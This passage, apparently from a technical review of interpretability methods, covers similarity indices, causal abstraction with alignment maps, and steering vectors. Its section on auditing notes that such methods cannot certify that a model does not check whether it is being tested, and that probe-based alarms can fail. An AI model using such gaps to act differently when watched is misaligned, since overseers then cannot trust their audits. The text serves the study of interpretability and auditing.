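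The tree index is weak evidence for the global half of that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of models that Shi and colleagues examined, these links made up about 88 percent of those the two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than expected by chance in at least 93 percent of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

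Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models order all distances the same way and differ only by an increasing map, such as a logarithm. They first fitted the best affine map between two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing map. Allowing any increasing map typically explained only about 0.1 percent of the discrepancy or less. The models therefore differ in which inputs are further apart, and changing the scale of the distances would not remove that difference.

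### How close a neighbour has to be

In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent. A photograph of a car may have no closer match in a set that small than another vehicle, so two models can agree simply because there are no better candidates. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million images and captions, the overlap in ten nearest neighbours between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more candidates, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make of car.

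A larger set makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer to the input. When Koepke and colleagues increased *k* with the size of the set, so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent, the overlap stayed stable. But a larger set doesn't always lower the overlap. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds hardly changed as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 items, whereas the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

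A claim about shared neighbours therefore has to state how near the neighbours are. Vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on how items are arranged within them. On photographs with long captions, Koepke and colleagues found that CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent as high as between two vision models, while RSA was only 51 to 58 percent as high. CKA depends mainly on a few dominant directions, and three of them accounted for 80 percent of its weight.

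The link between capability and alignment is also weaker in newer models. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, recent language models' alignment with DINOv2 levelled off instead of following the line fitted to the models in the original study. The original trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction.

### Perfect linear prediction with a CKA near zero

A low CKA can be misleading too. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) constructs two networks that compute the same function and contain the same information but have a CKA close to zero. Suppose both networks represent whether a text is in French and whether it is a question, and these two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A has *M* identical neurons for French and one for questions. Network B has one for French and *M* for questions. The next layer of each network divides its weights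 among the copies, so both networks give the same outputs.

Each network's activations predict the other's exactly. To get from A to B, one copies the French signal once and the question signal *M* times, and an invertible linear map can do this. But almost all the variation in A comes from French, and almost all the variation in B comes from questions. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the tables of dot products for the two features, A's table is $Mq_1 + q_2$ and B's is $q_1 + Mq_2$. The cosine between them is

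$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2 + 1}.$$

This is 1 when *M* is 1, about 0.20 when *M* is 10, and 0.02 when *M* is 100. A linear probe for either feature works perfectly in both networks for every value of *M*.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports a related problem for networks that store more features than they have neurons by letting features share directions. For such networks, CKA and RSA mainly measure whether the networks mix their features in the same way, so two networks with identical features can score low. Yamins and Nayebi suggest counting each distinct feature once before computing CKA. Under the conditions of their theorem, this restores a score of 1 for linearly equivalent networks, but it requires knowing which features are duplicates.

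In the other direction there is a guarantee. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if CKA is close enough to 1, a rotation with uniform rescaling must fit one representation to the other well. For a CKA of *c*, their bound implies that the share of variation left unexplained is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r(1-c)}{D}},$$

where *D* is the effective number of directions in the target representation and *r* can't exceed *n* − 1. With 1,024 inputs and *D* = 100, the bound allows up to 45 percent of the variation to remain unexplained at a CKA of 0.99, and it guarantees nothing at 0.95. Actual fits may be much better than this worst case, but many scores that people would describe as high are too low for the theorem to be of use.

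### What a high score supports

Two models can score almost 1 on a similarity index and still differ in what information can be decoded from them. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated coordinates. The first records the topic of a text and has a standard deviation of 10. The second records whether the text is deceptive and has a standard deviation of 1. Another model has only the first coordinate. The CKA between them is about 0.99995, yet a linear probe can detect deception in the first model and not in the second. The missing coordinate accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance, and CKA gives it even less weight. CCA doesn't give less weight to directions with low variance, and if there are many more inputs than neurons, a CCA of 1 between representations of equal width means that every linear probe on one has an exact counterpart on the other. But a CCA of 0.95 is an average over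 directions, and deception could be in one that doesn't match.

A CKA of exactly 1 means that all distances agree up to a common factor, so each text must have the same nearest neighbours in both models. At 0.99995, the neighbours can still differ. Among texts on nearly the same topic, for example, the small deception coordinate could decide which are closest in the first model, but the second model doesn't have that coordinate. Neighbours can also match when CKA is near zero, because Shi and colleagues describe representations with a CKA that low that agree on the order of every distance.

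High neighbour overlap is the right evidence for tools that use neighbours, such as an alarm that flags a message if most of its ten nearest labelled examples are attacks. The overlap has to be measured on a set about as dense as the one the alarm will use. Even then it isn't decisive, because a new neighbour may have the same label as the one it replaces.

Most safety tools need more information than a similarity index provides. Two models can have a CKA of 1 even if one model's activations are rotated by 90 degrees relative to the other's, which breaks an unchanged probe, or if they are three times as large, which makes the old alarm threshold wrong. An engineer can correct for both by fitting a map between the models' activations, but the index doesn't provide that map or measure how the rest of the network uses the representation. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that two tasks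 can have identical representations, and so a CKA of 1, while training updates to their output layers have zero alignment.

Low overall similarity does not necessarily prevent transfer either, as with the probes transferred between models from different developers. To check whether a transferred probe can replace another, a developer can run both on the same inputs and compare their scores, especially near the alarm threshold.

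## Matching a network to an algorithm through arbitrary invertible maps

Besides comparing networks with each other, researchers compare a network with an algorithm they can write down, to learn how the network reaches its answers. In *causal abstraction*, their main method, they change the network's activations and check whether its answers change as they would in the algorithm. The result, which looks like stronger evidence than a probe can give, depends on which maps they allow between activations and the algorithm's variables. If they allow every invertible map, almost any network matches any algorithm that gives the right answers.

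### Swapping a variable between two inputs

One task used to test abstract thought in infants and animals presents two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. For example, AABB and ABCD get "yes" and AABC gets "no". An obvious algorithm computes two variables, whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and answers "yes" if they are equal.

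To test whether a network runs this algorithm, a researcher picks a layer and an invertible function *φ*, the *alignment map*, which turns the layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the variable "the left pair matches". The researcher then chooses two inputs, a base such as AABC and a source such as DEFF, and makes a swap:

1. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and apply *φ* to both activations.
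2. Replace the base's "left pair" coordinates with the source's.
3. Apply the inverse of *φ* to get an activation again, and let the network finish its run from there.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the answers.

In AABC, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't. The value from DEFF changes the left variable to "doesn't match", so the two variables are equal and the algorithm outputs "yes". The network passes if it also outputs "yes". The test is demanding because the correct answer to both AABC and DEFF on their own is "no".

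*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines *interchange-intervention accuracy* as the share of input pairs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The standard method, distributed alignment search, uses a rotation for *φ*. It trains only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the matching task in which no sets of neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal them.

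### Why some map always works

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some choice of invertible maps gives an accuracy of 100 percent for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the rest of the network give that answer.
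- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with some room to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability one, if we ignore rounding and take the activations at all token positions together.

A simplified version of the proof, with one variable, constructs a map *φ* that sends the activation for input number *i* to the coordinates (*i*, *i*). The first coordinate stands for the variable. It identifies the input, so it determines the variable's value and everything else about the input.

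If AABC is input 1 and DEFF is input 2, the swap produces (2, 1). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activation they correspond to. The algorithm outputs "yes" after this swap, so we pick an unused activation from which the network also outputs "yes". We do the same for every other mixed pair. There are always enough unused activations, because a whole region of activations produces each answer. Without a swap, the coordinates (*i*, *i*) map back to the original activation, from which the network already gives the right answer.

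The map is in effect a lookup table that performs the algorithm's computation, so the later layers only need to be able to produce each answer. The same construction also matches the network to an algorithm whose variable stores the first object instead of a comparison.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: identity maps, which assign individual neurons to variables; linear maps, restricted to rotations and reflections; and non-linear maps, made from reversible neural networks.

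The first experiment used a small three-layer network trained on the matching task. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-variable algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network stores the two comparisons early. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were stored. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents a variable. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

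For one algorithm, whose variable stored the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the reversible network's limited capacity, because it could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly but not 1.28 million.

The next experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights.

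A random network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The perfect score is possible because accuracy is measured only on runs with a swap, where the map can supply answers that the network would not give by itself. A score of 100 percent is therefore no evidence that a model runs the algorithm, unless the researcher limits the map.

The results depended on how complex the map was. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end. Training seems to make the relevant information easier to extract, and a researcher using only the most powerful map would miss this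 change.

### The older version of the problem

Researchers who work with probes met this problem earlier, and Pimentel and colleagues made the following argument about language models in 2020. Since invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged, a layer that gives every text a different activation contains as much information about any property as the text does. Even in an untrained network, such a layer contains the information about whether a text contains a threat and whether its number of commas is prime. Saying that a layer contains some information can therefore distinguish it from other layers only if some layer gives different texts the same activation.

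Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) call two models perfectly similar if a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse connects their representations. Such a map exists between any two finite lists of distinct activations if the lists have the same length and the activations have at least two dimensions. Their comparisons are informative only because they train a particular kind of invertible network and test it on held-out texts.

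Hewitt and Liang's *control tasks*, from 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. A researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy. This is little evidence of how the network represents grammar if the probe also reaches 95 percent on the arbitrary labels, but better evidence if it reaches only 70 percent. Untrained networks provide a similar check for alignment maps.

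Usable information, the measure from Xu and colleagues, instead limits the probe to a stated family *V*:

$$I_V(h \to y) = H_V(y) - H_V(y \mid h).$$

Here $H_V(y \mid h)$ is the lowest average log loss that probes in the family can achieve when predicting the property *y* from the activation *h*. $H_V(y)$ is the lowest they can achieve without using the activation.

In the earlier example of three inputs, a linear probe could pick out the middle one until an invertible map put all three on a line. A guess that ignores the activation has an average loss of 0.92 bits. Before the map, a linear probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 0.92 bits. After the map, the best linear probe gives every input a one-third probability of being the middle one, so the usable information is zero. The mutual information is 0.92 bits both before and after the map.

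Linear probes are clearly the right family for a developer who plans to use one as an alarm. Choosing a family is harder for a claim about what the network itself uses, because the family should reflect what the later layers can compute.

### Limiting the map

Most work on causal abstraction allows only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this choice, from networks whose algorithm they knew. Their task has two equivalent descriptions. For example, a payment system might release money if either a manager has approved it and the recipient's identity is verified, or a director has approved it and the identity is verified. Equivalently, the identity must be verified and either the manager or the director must approve. Both algorithms give the same outputs, but only the second has a separate variable for identity.

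The researchers trained networks to use one algorithm or the other. In the layer trained to store the variables, identity and linear maps scored almost perfectly for the right algorithm and about 65 to 75 percent for the wrong one. With non-linear maps, this gap nearly or completely disappeared. However, the comparison favours simple maps because the training had placed the variables in chosen neurons. A network that stored its variables non-linearly could fail a test that used only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable this way, but they mention small recurrent networks that do.

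Linear maps can also appear to reveal mechanisms that don't exist. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and later layers ignore it. Another coordinate determines the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. Every subject is singular, so this coordinate is always −0.5. Now suppose we use the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, to represent gender. If we replace the component along this direction in a man's sentence with the one from a woman's sentence, the man's activation moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The model therefore appears to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

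*Parasite Features* reports this effect in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a general linear map on only two coordinates. The paper also uses this kind of map to find an apparent "carry the one" variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which changed the answers to two-digit additions by 10. Removing the two-dimensional plane the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This small drop isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the paper also links the same carry signal to changes by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would use.

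This weakens the case for linear maps but doesn't make them useless. The theorem in *Parasite Features* requires one direction that separates the inputs by the feature, another that steers the output, and enough distance between the groups of inputs relative to their spread, so it doesn't show that every algorithm can be fitted to every network.

Researchers could also report how accuracy rises with the complexity of the map, as probing researchers have done. This would have revealed the change during Pythia's training. However, nobody has a principled way to decide whether a linear map with 85 percent accuracy is better evidence than a two-layer map with 95 percent. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are inclined to read their Pythia results as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify this formally.

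### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof memorises every swap, so one might dismiss the theorem as an extreme case of overfitting. Geiger and colleagues make this objection more carefully. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map fits, but they consider this a minimal sense of "implements" that often explains little. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who really compares two relations in a task with faces should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

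They add that even multilayered reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but this is true mainly of the algorithm that stores the first object. For most of the other algorithms, the reversible networks learned the maps well, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues measured the maps' accuracy on held-out swaps. In the Pythia experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, yet the maps for random networks still scored 100 percent. Overfitting in the usual sense therefore can't explain the results.

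The training and test sentences had shared many names, so the researchers repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names in the two sets. They could no longer find a working map for the random network. For the trained network, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the random network probably depended on particular names, while those for the trained network used something that also applied to new names.

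So the reply is partly convincing if the new inputs differ from the old ones in the right way. But this test covered one model and one task, and it distinguished a network that can do the task from one that can't. An auditor usually has a capable network and wants to know which of several algorithms it runs. In the experiment with two equivalent algorithms, non-linear maps passed the held-out test for the wrong algorithm as well as the right one. That experiment drew its training and test inputs from the same distribution, so a harder test might still distinguish the algorithms.

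One could also restrict the interventions. Swaps already use only values that the network itself produces, which is why *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes agreement under swaps as a weaker condition than full causal abstraction. The proof gets around this limit by combining values from different inputs and sending the combinations to activations that no input produces. Requiring every swapped activation to occur naturally would block this step. However, it might also exclude legitimate swaps, and it would not reliably exclude the false mechanisms in *Parasite Features*, where a swap can produce an activation that the model normally reaches from other inputs.

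### What an auditor cannot certify

Suppose an auditor wants to certify that a network for approving payments runs an algorithm with a separate variable for the identity check. If the auditor accepts any invertible map, the certificate doesn't establish this, because a network that makes the right decisions and meets the other conditions would also earn a certificate for the algorithm without that variable. This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who plans to attach an alarm to the identity variable or block payments by changing it. Someone who only needs correct decisions on the tested inputs can tolerate it, but could have checked those decisions directly.

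Certificates that a model does *not* run some algorithm also fail. An auditor might want to rule out that a model determines whether it is being tested before it answers. However, an algorithm can include this step and still give the model's answers on every input in the audit. Under the theorem's conditions, some map matches the model to that algorithm, so the denial would be false for every model that meets the conditions, honest or not. The same applies to a claim that a safety check takes place in one layer and not in another.

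A certificate could be stronger evidence if the auditor fixed the family of maps in advance and reported how well the same family fits an untrained network and a rival algorithm with the same outputs. The test inputs should also differ from the training inputs in ways that matter for deployment. Even with linear maps, the auditor would have to check that the network normally uses the variable. The carry signal in Llama passed the swap test even though the model could add almost as well without it.

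## Steering vectors and the directions they single out

Steering is a simpler intervention than swapping a variable between two inputs, because the researcher only adds one fixed vector to the activations and checks whether the text changes. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a steering vector for politeness and the weights of a linear probe for politeness are both lists of 4,096 numbers. The two lists transform differently when the coordinates of the activations change, so they are not interchangeable, though their shared format makes them easy to confuse.

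### Two lists that follow different rules

If an invertible matrix $A$ turns every activation $h$ into $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ and probe weights $w$ become

$$v' = Av, \qquad w' = A^{-\top} w.$$

Engineers use the same two rules to carry steering vectors and probes from one model to another. The product $w^\top v$, the amount that steering adds to the probe's score, doesn't change.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, formality and politeness. A probe for politeness reads only the second coordinate, so its weights are (0, 1). The steering vector that raises politeness by one unit and leaves formality unchanged is also (0, 1). Now apply the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + 3*y*, *y*) and let the later layers undo it, so that the model's outputs stay the same. The steering vector becomes (3, 1), while the probe's weights are still (0, 1), so the angle between them grows from 0 to about 72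 degrees.

The probe's weights and the steering vector are no longer interchangeable. Adding the probe's weights (0, 1) to the new activations has the same effect as adding (−3, 1) to the old ones, so the replies become more polite but also much less formal. Using the steering vector (3, 1) as a probe gives a score of 3*x* + 10*y* in the old coordinates, which mixes formality and politeness.

Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that converts probe weights into a steering vector correctly in any coordinates is the one that always returns zero. In two dimensions, for example, the weights (0, 1) stay the same under the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *ky*, *y*) for every *k*, so the rule must return a vector that these maps also leave unchanged, which means one of the form (*x*, 0). But the weights also stay the same under (*x*, *y*) → (2*x*, *y*), which doubles (*x*, 0), so *x* must be zero.

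Converting a probe's weights into a steering vector requires an *inner product*, a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. If the inner product of *a* and *b* is $a^\top M b$, the weights $w$ correspond to the vector $M^{-1}w$, because its inner product with any activation is the probe's score without the bias. For the ordinary dot product, $M$ is the identity matrix and the vector is $w$ itself. Anyone who reports the cosine between a probe and a steering vector has chosen the dot product, often without mentioning it.

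The choice is harmless if only some transformations count as changes of description. A rotation turns the steering vector and the probe's weights in the same way. A uniform stretch preserves their directions but changes their lengths. For example, if all activations double, the steering vector doubles and the probe's weights halve. Yao and colleagues conclude that comparing directions by cosine requires angles in activation space to be meaningful, and that adding the probe's weights as a steering vector also requires absolute lengths to be meaningful. They accept that an angle in one trained model is a fact about that model. To claim more, a researcher would have to show that the angle is stable across training runs.

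### An inner product based on words

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for an inner product justified by more than convenience. They worked with the last layer, where the dot product of the final activation and a token's vector gives the token's logit. A concept such as gender has one direction in the space of token vectors and another in the space of activations. In the first space, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" acts as a probe, since its dot product with the final activation is the log-ratio of the two words' probabilities. In the second, the concept's direction is a steering vector, which makes words like "queen" more likely when added to the activation.

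To connect the two sides, Park and colleagues used pairs of concepts that can vary independently. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that concepts are *causally separable* when every combination of their values gives a well-defined word. Gender and language qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Translation into French and translation into Russian do not, because one word can't be the result of both. A *causal inner product* is one that makes the output-side directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

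The usual version uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the token vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction:

$$\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b.$$

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent description, which is to *whiten* the token vectors (transform them so that they vary equally in every direction) and then take the ordinary dot product.

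For example, in the table's toy vocabulary of four words, "queen" minus "king" is (1, 0) and "roi" minus "king" is (1, 1), so the raw directions for gender and language are 45 degrees apart.

| Word | Token vector | Logit change from adding (1, 0) | Logit change from adding (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

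Adding the gender probe (1, 0) to an activation favours the feminine words, but it also favours the French ones. For these four words,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is zero. Multiplying the gender probe by this matrix gives (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1). As the last column shows, adding that vector favours the feminine words equally in both languages and doesn't favour French.

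The method also works under changes of coordinates. When activations change by $A$ and token vectors by its inverse transpose, the covariance $\Sigma$ changes with them, and $\Sigma^{-1}w$ becomes $A\Sigma^{-1}w$, as a steering vector should. The covariance supplies the extra information that the impossibility result requires, so the conversion doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates that the outputs leave undetermined.

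If there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, the definition determines the direction of each steering vector, because the vector must not affect any of the other concepts. It does not determine the vector's length. The method is also difficult to apply to some traits that matter for safety. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that truthfulness has no particular word pairs, and most steering takes place in middle layers, where no token vectors act directly on the activations.

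### Right angles that whitening produces

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating right angles between separable concepts as evidence that the model keeps those concepts apart, because the same right angles occur "practically everywhere, even at places they should not".

Whitening alone can make the differences between unrelated pairs of words perpendicular. If the vectors of four words are points in three-dimensional space that don't all lie in one plane, whitening moves them to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whatever the words are. Opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular, so if the words are "king", "queen", "spoon" and "Tuesday", then "queen" minus "king" is perpendicular to "spoon" minus "Tuesday". The same happens in higher dimensions when there is exactly one more word than dimensions.

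This exact result doesn't apply to real vocabularies, which have many more words than dimensions. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.016 in absolute value. Whitening helps by removing the few dominant directions that many differences would otherwise share.

A small inner product between two concepts is therefore weak evidence unless arbitrary word pairs give larger ones. This caveat applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which treats values near zero as a sign that two languages are approximately separable. Its clearly nonzero values are more informative because they are harder to explain by whitening.

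The inner product is still useful for steering despite the objection. In the tetrahedron example, the converted vector for "queen" minus "king" raises "queen" relative to "king" and changes the logits of "spoon" and "Tuesday" by equal amounts, even though "spoon" minus "Tuesday" isn't a concept.

### What the length of a steering vector means

Researchers usually report steering strength as a coefficient that multiplies the vector before they add it to the model's activations. The same coefficient can correspond to quite different strengths, because researchers use several conventions for the vector's length.

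| Length of the vector | What a coefficient of 2 adds | Changes of activations that leave the effect the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw difference between two averages | twice that difference | invertible affine maps |
| One unit | a displacement of length 2 | isometries |
| One standard deviation of the activations along the direction | two standard deviations | similarity transformations |

The last column assumes that the later layers compensate for the change. Yao and colleagues find all three ideas in well-known methods. Activation Addition does not normalise the difference. Contrastive Activation Addition gives vectors for different behaviours the same length within a layer, but not across layers, although activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer. Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making answers more truthful, rescales the direction to unit length and multiplies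 it by the standard deviation.

Dividing a steering vector's effect by its length can reverse a conclusion about which trait is easier to steer a model towards. Suppose that, with a coefficient of 1, a raw formality vector of length 8 raises a formality score by 0.4, and a raw humour vector of length 4 raises a humour score by 0.3. The model seems easier to steer towards formality. But per unit of length, the formality score rises by 0.05 and the humour score by 0.075, so humour seems easier.

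Comparisons between layers have the same problem. If activations have a typical length of 20 in an early layer and 100 in a late one, a steering vector of length 10 is half the length of a typical activation in the early layer and a tenth in the late one. A finding that steering works best in early layers could just reflect this difference.

Claims that use the raw convention stay true under the most transformations, but they depend on the prompts. Contrasting "extremely rude" with "extremely polite" will probably give a longer vector than contrasting "curt" with "polite", even if both point the same way. To compare two vectors, researchers can avoid most of these choices by adjusting each coefficient until both vectors change the trait by the same amount, and then comparing the side effects.

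### The claim that many directions act alike

Even with a convention for length, another direction might work just as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many do. For small pushes, the logits after steering are approximately

$$o + \alpha J v,$$

where $o$ is the list of logits without steering, $\alpha$ is the coefficient, and the matrix $J$ records how much each logit changes per unit change in each coordinate of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, adding it to $v$ makes no difference to the logits. For example, if the later layers read only the first two of three coordinates, the steering vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) have the same effect. The set of all such unread vectors is the *null space* of $J$.

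The algebra is correct when $J$ has a nonzero null space, but the proof doesn't show that this is true in trained models. $J$ has a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. With about 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, its null space could contain only the zero vector. $J$ also varies from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ would have to be in the null space for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath expect far fewer directions to have a noticeable effect, estimating 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But they estimated the null space from activations on 200 prompts, not from $J$. Two hundred activations span at most 200 dimensions, so this method would make at least 90 percent of Qwen's dimensions appear to be in the null space, whatever the later layers do. Steering along a direction can also have a strong effect even if activations hardly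 vary in that direction.

An earlier version of the paper describes behavioural experiments on formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, the researchers computed a steering vector $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message on the same topic. They then drew random vectors perpendicular to $v$, added each one to $v$, and compared the text the model produced with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. A scoring function rated each text from 0 to 1, mainly by counting words and phrases typical of the trait.

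The scores hardly differed. The average effect size (the difference between the two mean scores divided by their standard deviation) was 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, and researchers usually call anything below 0.2 negligible. The paper's latest version covers formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and adds prompts with new topics and genres. On these new prompts, effect sizes reached about 0.7, which most researchers would call medium to large. The abstract's statement that the equivalence "persists across diverse prompt distributions" is therefore too strong.

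### Noise tolerance or rival directions

The altered vector still contains all of $v$, so its effect on the model doesn't show that the added component can steer too. The small effect sizes may show only that steering tolerates noise.

The amount of noise is also unclear. The earlier version describes sizing the perpendicular part so that the altered vector is about as long as $v$. But adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so either that part was small or the researchers rescaled the sum.

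One of the paper's comparisons used the random perpendicular vectors alone, with no component along $v$, which seems to answer the noise objection. By the paper's measure, these vectors had 96 to 101 percent of the original's effect. This would be strong evidence for rival directions, but it contradicts the null-space argument. A vector in the null space has no effect, whether it is added to $v$ or used alone, so the argument predicts an effect of zero.

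The result is also hard to explain if the vectors' effects are approximately linear. If a random vector makes text more formal, its negative should then make text less formal by about the same amount. Both are equally likely to be drawn, so the average effect over many draws should be close to zero.

More likely, the scores were barely sensitive to steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention that the scores hit a ceiling. For Qwen's formality, they describe a difference of 0.022 as less than 2.5 percent, which implies scores of around 0.9 out of 1. If unsteered text scores 0.89, text steered with $v$ 0.90, and text steered with a random vector 0.89, the random vector reaches 99 percent of $v$'s score without having any effect.

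The ceiling may also explain why the scores from the two vectors correlated only weakly across prompts, between 0.02 and 0.41 with ten random vectors per trait. But if it does, it also makes the small effect sizes less impressive.

The latest version also measures changes in the logits. For formality in Qwen, the random perpendicular vector moved the logits almost as far as the steering vector did (40.9 versus 43.7), so the later layers clearly respond to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the steering vector shifts many words consistently towards the trait, while the random vector's changes scatter across the vocabulary and cancel out in the score. This explanation is plausible, but it describes tolerance to noise rather than a second direction for formality.

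Evidence for a rival direction requires a vector that has no component along $v$, makes text more formal than unsteered text when added, and makes it less formal when subtracted. Whether a vector has a component along $v$ depends on the inner product. In the first example of this section, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the change of coordinates turns them into (1, 0) and (3, 1), which are about 18 degrees apart. Two vectors that aren't multiples of each other stay that way under any invertible linear map, so it is safer to claim that they aren't multiples than that they are perpendicular.

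A narrower version of the claim holds up well. A test of behaviour identifies a steering vector only up to changes that the test doesn't measure. Any score misses some effects of steering, and the word-counting scores measure very little. In the four-word vocabulary, for example, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, −1) both raise "queen" relative to "king" by 1, so a researcher can't distinguish the two vectors by counting only English gendered words, but can by counting French words too.

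### Whether extra structure helps

The paper's versions differ on whether anything can single out one direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract from an earlier stage of the work, states that identifiability can be recovered under structural assumptions, and lists statistical independence, sparsity, validation in several environments and consistency across layers. One version of the full paper includes a similar claim as a proposition but leaves a full evaluation of the conditions to future work.

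The latest abstract drops the claim and only calls for "structural constraints beyond behavioral testing". An appendix argues that more varied prompts can't remove the ambiguity because the same directions go undetected with every prompt. That argument conflicts with the earlier suggestion that testing in several environments would help, but it assumes, without demonstrating, that the prompts share a null space. Dropping the claim was sensible because little testing supported it, but its removal isn't evidence that structural constraints can't help.

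*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that one kind of structure does single out directions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, but these features aren't guaranteed to match separate concepts. A *sparse shift autoencoder* is instead trained to describe the difference between two texts' activations using as few changes as possible, and it doesn't need labels for what changed.

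The first of the proof's two stages assumes that activations depend linearly on the underlying concepts, that the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, and that the changes are varied enough to span all of those concepts. Under these assumptions, accurate reconstruction identifies the changes up to an invertible linear map. This isn't enough for steering, because each learned direction could still mix several concepts.

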